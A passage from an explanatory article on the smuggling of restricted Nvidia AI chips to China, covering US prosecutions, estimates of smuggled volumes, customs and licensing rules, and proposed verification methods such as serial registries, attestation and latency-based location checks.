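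The article covers five American prosecutions with 14 defendants in total. In a Tampa case, the official buyer was a property company that prosecutors said had never completed a property deal. They said the group had exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model, before agents stopped two further shipments. In Los Angeles, the shipping papers named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and appeared valid when the goods left, since neither country required a licence at the time. The five cases have so far produced guilty pleas, some judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

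### The dummy servers

The biggest of the five cases by value involves Super Micro servers. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* doesn't name Super Micro, but EconoTimes does.

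Prosecutors allege that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, with false documents that presented it as the end user. The servers went through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

The $2.5 billion is the value of the purchases, and the Justice Department doesn't say that all of it went to China. It alleges that at least $510 million worth of servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025. That is more than half of what Russia spent in an average month of 2023 on all goods on the Common High Priority List.

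The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to hide the missing servers. Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, according to EconoTimes, but prosecutors say the auditors were looking at replicas. Some of the same replicas were in place when the US Commerce Department came to inspect. A recording from 18 December 2025, just before that inspection, allegedly shows Sun and others swapping the serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say Sun answered questions during the inspection while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

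The published evidence consists mainly of encrypted messages, false paperwork, photographs and surveillance video. Customs records alone would have been of little use, because the declared route was legal and the company at the end of it had really ordered the servers. The department doesn't say how the investigation began.

Sun agreed in November 2026 to plead guilty to four counts and to testify if prosecutors ask him to. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is a fugitive. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Prosecutors describe Super Micro's compliance team as a victim of the deception, in which a member of the company's board allegedly took part.

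In a separate case in Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips entered China.

### Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 American prosecutors added the Chinese businessman Sam Shao to the Super Micro case as its third current defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses him of using his companies as a front for server orders meant for Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, and for customers in China. Some of Megaspeed's customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military.

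*DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Shao is also accused of financing purchases and helping to coordinate shipments. He faces up to 30 years in prison if convicted on all three counts, but he is a fugitive, so a court may never test the evidence against him. Megaspeed is not a defendant and has denied wrongdoing.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had known since 2024 of a US government investigation into Megaspeed. Nvidia had tried to check on chips it had sold to the company. The chips often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months after delivery, and Huang said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want every box inspected, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed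 in June 2025.

Huang also told the committee that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Prosecutors unsealed the new indictment five days later. His statement is compatible with the indictment, because a supplier that isn't allowed to open the boxes can't prove much, and prosecutors can obtain messages and bank records that Nvidia has no right to see.

### Tenders, contracts and repair shops

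Reporters have also used Chinese procurement records. Universities and public bodies in China publish tenders, and the notice of the winning bid often names the product. In April 2024 Reuters reported that ten Chinese organisations had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips, according to tenders dated between November 2023 and February 2024. Super Micro, Dell and the Taiwanese company Gigabyte made the servers, and little-known Chinese retailers sold them.

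Nvidia replied that the tenders specified products widely available before the restrictions and were not evidence of a violation by any of its partners. The United States had widened its controls only in late 2023, so a retailer could have sold stock it had imported legally. An old date code on a chip from a missile leaves the same doubt. Tenders are good evidence of who wanted the chips, but not of how the chips arrived. Buyers who want to hide their purchases can also stop publishing tenders.

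That defence doesn't work for chips that could never legally be exported to China. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that Chinese sellers had supplied at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. The most popular was the B200, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell there.

The same month, Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify plans for data centres in western China that called for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. But the plans may describe only what developers hoped to buy, and former American officials told Bloomberg they thought there were only about 25,000 such chips in all of China.

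### Nvidia's argument that smuggling is impractical

For years Nvidia denied that its best chips were reaching China in this way. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tons and won't fit in a backpack. When the Financial Times published its findings, Nvidia called building data centres from smuggled products a losing proposition, because it provides service and support only for authorised products. In December 2025 the company responded to a report of sham data centres in Southeast Asia by saying that it had seen nothing to substantiate the report and that such smuggling seemed "farfetched".

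A week or so later, according to prosecutors, Sun was getting the dummy servers ready for the Commerce Department.

The weight of AI servers is a weak reason to think they are hard to divert. It makes them difficult to carry in suitcases, but the servers in these cases travelled as ordinary freight, and a two-ton rack is a normal load for a lorry. Most of the documented cases also involve single chips or eight-chip servers, which are much easier to move than a full rack.

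The lack of servicing is a more serious obstacle. AI chips fail fairly often under heavy use, and a large cluster will probably run less reliably without the maker's help. This makes smuggled chips less valuable but doesn't prevent their sale. Reuters also found in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia's restricted chips, one of which handled up to 500 a month. That much repair work means there are more than a handful of these chips in China, though some arrived legally before the controls.

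Huang dropped his general denial at the Senate hearing. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled". He maintained that Nvidia follows the rules and never knowingly diverted anything, and he blamed a supply chain in which the chips pass to "our customers' customers' customer". Scribner reports that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

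Nvidia's remaining defence is close to the one that makers of capacitors and relays have offered since 2022, but it is less convincing for AI servers. Asking where each relay went would cost too much when a relay sells for a few dollars, whereas a server costs as much as a house, so its seller can afford a visit to check on it. The Megaspeed episode shows that Nvidia could make such visits and stop selling when a customer was evasive. The checks seem to have come rather late, as Nvidia had known of the government's investigation since the previous year.

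### How many chips reach China

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In June 2025 it put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000.

Later cases allow a rough check. Most are reported in dollars, which the table converts into a number of chips. It assumes eight chips per server and a server price of either $270,000, as in the Indian shipments to Russia, or $500,000, which is closer to what Chinese buyers seem to have paid for newer models in 2025.

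| Reported or alleged trade | Value | Chips at $500,000 a server | Chips at $270,000 a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers sent to China, April–May 2025 | $510 million | 8,000 | 15,000 |
| Sales in China over three months of 2025 | $1 billion | 16,000 | 30,000 |
| All purchases by the Southeast Asian company, 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion | 40,000 | 74,000 |

The rows can't be added together. The first is part of the third, and some of the same servers may be in the second.

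If prosecutors are right about spring 2025, one group moved about 10,000 chips in a few weeks, which is the low end of the CNAS range for the whole trade in a year. The CNAS range covers a different year, but 10,000 now looks too low for 2025. The CNAS median of 140,000 is plausible, but the public cases don't establish it. Reaching it would take between two and four schemes as large as all of the Southeast Asian company's purchases, or a full year of sales at slightly more than the highest rate in the second row.

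The price of a server changes the result by a factor of about two, but the share of the trade that nobody has discovered matters much more. For example, if investigators knew of 20,000 diverted chips in a year, the total would be 40,000 if they had found half of the trade and 400,000 if they had found a twentieth. The undiscovered share cannot be measured well, because the cases that come to light are probably the large ones, the careless ones and those with an informant. The wide CNAS range is therefore more useful than its median, which people quote far more often.

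Former officials' estimate of 25,000 would fit the low end of the range, but it covered all the restricted chips in China, and they gave it before most of the recent cases became public. It would be hard to maintain today, because a single confirmed scheme of $2.5 billion would involve more chips than that, even at the higher price.

Chip counts also don't distinguish between old and new models. An A100 from the Tampa case has a small fraction of the computing power of a B300 from the Taiwanese case, so two estimates with the same number of chips can represent very different amounts of computing power.

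### What American law now allows

Some of this trade has since become legal. On 8 December 2025, the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200, one of the two models in that case, to approved customers in China.

In November 2026, Congress released licence records for AI chip sales to China. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), and the Commerce Department's BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that 150,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. The US defence department lists both as Chinese military companies,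 though it added some of the approved buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and are recorded as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Their total is therefore an upper limit on legal deliveries under these licences, and it is more than six times CNAS's median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024.

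Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The House committee also says that Nvidia proposed to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales. The committee describes them only as possible fronts, and its announcement does not explain how it identified them.

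At the same time, BIS has tightened the rules for other countries. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. BIS cited the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster. The paperwork in the Los Angeles case would no longer be enough, because a shipment to Malaysia or Singapore now needs a licence. A buyer with convincing false documents could still apply for one, so the rule's effectiveness will depend on how well officials check applicants.

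The same rule covers remote access, which had let Chinese companies use restricted chips without importing any. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, on reports that Chinese developers were using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments.

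An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Data centres that already provide more than this have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

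Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add controls, according to AP. Neither is law yet.

New evidence from China is harder to interpret because some chips are licensed and others are banned. A photograph of a B200 in a Chinese data centre is still strong evidence of diversion, but an H200 in the same building could have been smuggled or could be one of the hundreds of thousands that BIS has approved. An investigator would need to know the buyer and the delivery date to tell which.

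## Which steps of the weapons method work for AI chips

Investigators who trace a weapon start with a part recovered from it and work back towards the seller. They rarely get to open a diverted AI server, so it is often most practical to start by checking whether the intended customer still has the chip.

| Step | Missile and drone parts | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Physical recovery | Wreckage supplies thousands of parts | Rarely possible |
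| Identification | Usually a model and a batch | Often a single unit |
| Trace request | Many makers and long chains of traders | Few makers, but similar traders further down |
| HS codes | Mix missile parts with household electronics | Mix banned, licensed and unrestricted hardware |
| Partner-reported statistics | Most parts are too cheap to show up | Large diversions can show up in small markets |
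| Prices | Rough, because products differ | Better, because models are standard |
| Court evidence | Links to a particular attack are hard to prove | Prosecutors don't need such a link |

### Substitutes for wreckage

Tenders and resale listings are the easiest substitutes to find, and reporters have already used tenders. A listing shows that someone claims to have restricted chips, but the number of listings is a poor guide to the number of chips, because some advertised servers may not exist and many dealers can advertise the same server. A photograph with a legible serial number would be much better evidence.

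Research papers are another source, because AI researchers often name the hardware they used to train a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip made for the Chinese market that Nvidia could legally sell there until late 2023. That is fairly good evidence about one model, but a company with smuggled chips can leave them out of its papers.

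The workload of repair shops in Shenzhen is a poor guide to the number of AI chips in China. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. One Shenzhen shop handled up to 500 restricted chips a month, or 6,000 a year. At the American rate, that much work would require 1.3 million chips, which is implausible for one small shop. Chips in China may fail more often because they are older or were damaged in transit, and many repairs are probably too minor to count as replacements.

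Employees may know things that no public document records. An anonymous tip started the Singapore investigation. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who give BIS credible information about smuggling, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026). Rewards would probably also attract false tips, which BIS would need staff to check.

Satellite images can show a data centre's size, cooling equipment and power supply, which limit the number of chips it can run. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, a site with a 30-megawatt supply can run at most 20,000 chips. But the images can't show who made the chips, because a data centre full of Chinese processors looks much the same from above as one full of smuggled Nvidia processors.

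Power demand is more useful as evidence at the declared destination. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case bought servers with roughly 40,000 to 74,000 chips, which on the same assumption would need 60 to 111 megawatts. Those servers would fill a large data centre or several smaller ones, and an analyst could check whether the company owned or rented that much capacity.

Inspectors can also visit the site, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective but too expensive for routine use. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, since AI can now generate live video of an ordinary server hall. They therefore recommend that the auditor direct the camera and make unexpected requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code.

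In inspections of this kind, an inspector in Malaysia can find that 500 servers are missing but will learn little about where they went. Nuclear inspections in Iraq had a similar weakness: the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine checks of particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### What a serial number can do

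An AI server and the processor boards inside it normally have unique serial numbers, unlike an ordinary microcontroller. A legible number could therefore lead investigators to a single sale rather than a whole batch.

The first sales should also be easier to trace. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them. Others go through server makers such as Dell, Lenovo and HPE, or through a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. The distributors mostly sell to resellers, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as a diffuse network of smaller firms around the world. An investigator tracing chips through these resellers faces the same difficulty as with missile parts.

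American law gives Nvidia and the server makers some reason to look further. They are not liable for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips, but they must ask questions when they see warning signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out.

BIS can see customers and quantities in licence applications and export filings, but these records show cumulative shipments rather than what a data centre holds today. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, though data centres in a special programme for approved users must keep them and report twice a year. Elsewhere, an inspector may arrive without knowing which serial numbers should be there, so Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of chips and their owners.

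A sticker is also easy to move to another machine, as the alleged dummy servers showed. The chip's electronic identity is much harder to copy. Advanced AI chips contain a unique cryptographic key, which they can use to sign a message to prove which chip sent it, a process called attestation. A replica with the right sticker can't produce the right signature, so an inspector who insists on seeing the machines switched on has a good chance of exposing it.

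Avellar and Grunewald suggest another test for which a registry would be useful. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner a short deadline, perhaps 24 to 48 hours, to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If the owner has diverted a share *d* of its chips and BIS asks for *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

If a tenth of the chips are missing, 20 requests will include at least one of them about 88% of the time. If only 2% are missing, the chance is 33%. These are good odds for so little effort, but the deadline looks too long. A flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler on good terms with the buyer could bring a chip back in time. The paper suggests using an established courier, but this would help only if the courier collected the chip directly from the data centre.

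Warranty claims can also reveal a diverted chip, because a customer who wants a repair normally has to give the serial number and an address. This is presumably one reason independent repair shops in Shenzhen are so busy.

Software can keep a more continuous record. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's free monitoring service, uses a small program on each server to send data about temperature, power, use and faults to the company's cloud. Nvidia says the service can also verify, daily or on demand, that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. Verification works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service can only monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200 in Operation Gatekeeper. The buyer of a smuggled server also has no reason to install the program.

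### HS codes for AI hardware

Four HS codes cover most AI hardware, depending on how the seller has packaged it:

| HS code | AI hardware | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | A bare processor | Almost every other processor and microcontroller |
| 8473.30 | A processor board declared as a computer part | Motherboards and memory modules |
| 8471.80 | A processor board declared as a separate unit | Graphics cards for gaming |
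| 8471.50 | A complete server | Web servers and many desktop computers |

Customs services don't all classify processor boards in the same way, so one product can appear under different codes in two countries' figures.

The customs codes are too broad because they describe what a product is for, while American controls on AI chips depend mainly on performance. A B200 server that Nvidia may not sell to China, an H200 server with a licence and a web server for a hotel chain can all fall under 8471.50. The codes for missile parts are also too broad, but an investigator can assume that a Russian arms factory should not be importing any of those parts from the coalition. An investigator cannot assume the same about a Chinese internet company's servers, because it buys many of them legally.

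American exporters must file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves. BIS, the Census Bureau and the border agency can read these filings, but the public can't. Outside researchers depend on HS codes, or on commercial records from countries where declarations name the product, like the records that identified the Dell servers sent from India to Russia.

### How large a diversion has to be

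AI servers are so expensive that a diversion might show up in a country's trade totals. In an invented example, a trading hub imports an average of $2 billion of servers a month, with a standard deviation of $300 million (15%). If an analyst flags only months more than two standard deviations above average, a diversion would have to add more than $600 million of servers to an otherwise average month before the analyst noticed it.

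| | Large hub | Small hub |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly imports | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Normal variation | 15% | 30% |
| Extra imports needed to stand out | $600 million | $30 million |
| The same in servers at $500,000 each | 1,200 | 60 |
| The same in AI chips, eight per server | 9,600 | 480 |
| The same in components at $5 each | 120 million | 6 million |

The last row assumes that the hub's imports of ordinary chips have the same size and variation as its server imports. At $5 per part, all the foreign parts in a year of Geran-2 launches would cost about $50 million, as much as 100 AI servers. Even if the whole year's supply passed through the large hub in one month, it would be only a twelfth of the amount needed to stand out.

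AI servers come much closer to being detectable in customs data. Prosecutors say that $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. A flow of that size would be just too small to detect in the large hub's data but unmistakable in the small hub's.

A steady flow is easier to detect than a single shipment because random variation partly cancels out over time. Over twelve months, the normal variation in the monthly average falls to about $87 million (300 ÷ √12), so an extra $173 million a month would stand out, though that is still about 33,000 chips a year.

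These thresholds are probably too low for a real hub. The calculation assumes the analyst knows what imports would have been without smuggling. But countries such as Malaysia have been building data centres quickly, and one new site can add more to imports than a smuggling ring can.

### Prices and court evidence

Prices should be a better measure for AI chips than for machine tools, which vary much more in quality. A B200 server is much the same product wherever it is sold, so if it costs $400,000 in Texas and $600,000 in Shenzhen, the premium is 50%.

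A change in the premium is harder to explain. A fall could mean that more smuggled servers are reaching China, that fewer people want them, or that BIS has licensed a substitute. Advertised prices may also differ from what buyers pay, and a server without a warranty ought to be cheaper. Renting also limits the premium, because a Chinese company has little reason to pay double for a smuggled server if it can legally rent a server in another country.

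Court cases have so far produced some of the best evidence about AI chips. Prosecutors have to prove an illegal export or a lie about the customer, but they don't have to connect a company's conduct to anyone's injuries, which the Ukrainian plaintiffs in Texas failed to do. An order worth hundreds of millions of dollars also leaves more messages and bank transfers than a box of relays, and justifies a bigger investigation. But a trial can come years after the chips were shipped.

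### Renting chips in another country

When a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, there are no diverted goods to trace. The servers are at the location listed in the export papers and their serial numbers match, so an inspector would find nothing wrong.

The evidence has to come from the company that runs the data centre, which has records of each customer's contracts, payments and computing use. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect in November, requires data centres and chip exporters to check whether anyone in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

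The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But the same servers can switch from recommending videos to training a language model, so someone would have to check what the customer runs on them.

Nvidia has started asking neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips and rent them out, for their customer lists before it allocates any chips, according to a report in The Information summarised in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Neoclouds must also say how much capacity each customer needs. A list won't help much if a Chinese company rents through a Singapore subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. Company filings could reveal the connection, as they did for the Orlan-10's maker and its importer.

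Avellar and Grunewald also propose audits of the computing that a provider supplies to each customer. These could expose, for example, a small games studio that rents 2,000 AI chips, though the paper rates such audits as only moderately effective.

### Checking a chip's location by timing its replies

Location verification uses technical checks to confirm that an AI chip is in the country its owner claims. The best-developed method measures how quickly the chip replies to a message, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). This method is harder to fool than GPS or an internet address.

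A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs the message with its secret key and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the time taken limits how far away it can be:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore sends a chip a request and gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. The round trip to Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, and 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

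A slow reply proves much less, because networks are often congested and an owner can add a delay on purpose. Investigators can estimate where the chip is by combining its distances from several landmarks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes these network-based methods as a useful supplement but insufficient on their own. It also suggests satellite links for chips near the border of a restricted country, where greater precision matters.

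Avellar and Grunewald warn that a determined owner could use private fibre to make a chip seem closer than it is if the system estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, so replies might normally take 20 milliseconds for every 1,000 kilometres. A chip 2,000 kilometres away on a direct private line could also reply in 20 milliseconds and appear to be only 1,000 kilometres away. Private fibre still couldn't exceed the physical limit on signal speed, so a cautious system would rely on that limit and use many landmarks close to the chips. Someone who took control of a landmark server could falsify the measurements directly.

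Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not two neighbouring data centres apart.

Cost is a small obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The highest annual figure is about the price of 25 AI servers. Developers have tested a basic version on Nvidia's H100.

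The method's main weakness is that a chip can respond only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network. Servers in a warehouse or on a lorry can't respond, and neither can smuggled servers that their new owner keeps offline. In the Megaspeed case, chips reportedly stayed in their boxes for weeks or months after delivery, so a lack of response alone would not have shown that anything was wrong.

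Location checks would therefore work best with a registry of exported chips and a deadline for reporting. If every exported chip had to report its location within, say, 60 days of delivery, BIS would have a list of those that hadn't and could send inspectors to look for them. It would probably learn of most diversions from missing reports, since few smugglers would let a chip report from Shenzhen.

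### Security, privacy and sales

Critics say location checks would make the chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the new features could compromise the systems that use the chips. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips should have no "kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

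Nvidia's argument is stronger against kill switches than against location checks. A kill switch would let an outsider disable a chip, which is much more dangerous than a location check in which the chip sends a signed reply to a timing message. Any new firmware can contain mistakes, but Nvidia has since released its own monitoring software. It describes the program on each server as read-only and has published the source code for customers to inspect.

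The privacy objection depends on how much information the check collects. The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says timing-based checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That claim is reasonable for a test that reveals a chip's identity and rough location. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily a customer uses each chip, and a foreign company might well not want an American supplier to have that information.

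Some sellers worry about losing business. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that supplies customers in Malaysia. He complained, mainly about the new licensing rule, that honest customers who had already passed background checks faced a new layer of compliance. He said he would gladly adopt the tracking software if it helped his customers get approval.

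His answer fits the Center for AI Safety's argument that verification could increase sales, because BIS could approve more exports if it knew where the chips were. Neither side has offered much evidence of how foreign buyers would respond. The buyers' response probably depends on whether they have a good alternative to Nvidia.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require exported AI chips to have protection against diversion. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

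The industry has been inconsistent about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Still, the H100 test and Nvidia's own product make it hard to defend calling the requirements infeasible.

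The version of the bill that the committee approved in March lets the Commerce Department choose how chips' locations are checked (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Periodic audits at the customer's site would be enough, so the department wouldn't have to require checks by timing. It would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the location-check requirement.

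Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler would have time to prepare. The alleged sticker-swapping in the Super Micro case supports this concern. The department could still make surprise visits, because the text doesn't rule them out.

Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it and two other chip bills. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The final text was due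 within days and may differ from the version Rehman read.

Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, was at first optional for customers. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes how it measures delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. It will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

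Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled into China in 2024. Nvidia hasn't given a start date for the new requirement, listed the models it covers or explained what will happen to a neocloud that refuses. It also hasn't said whether BIS will see the data outside an audit.
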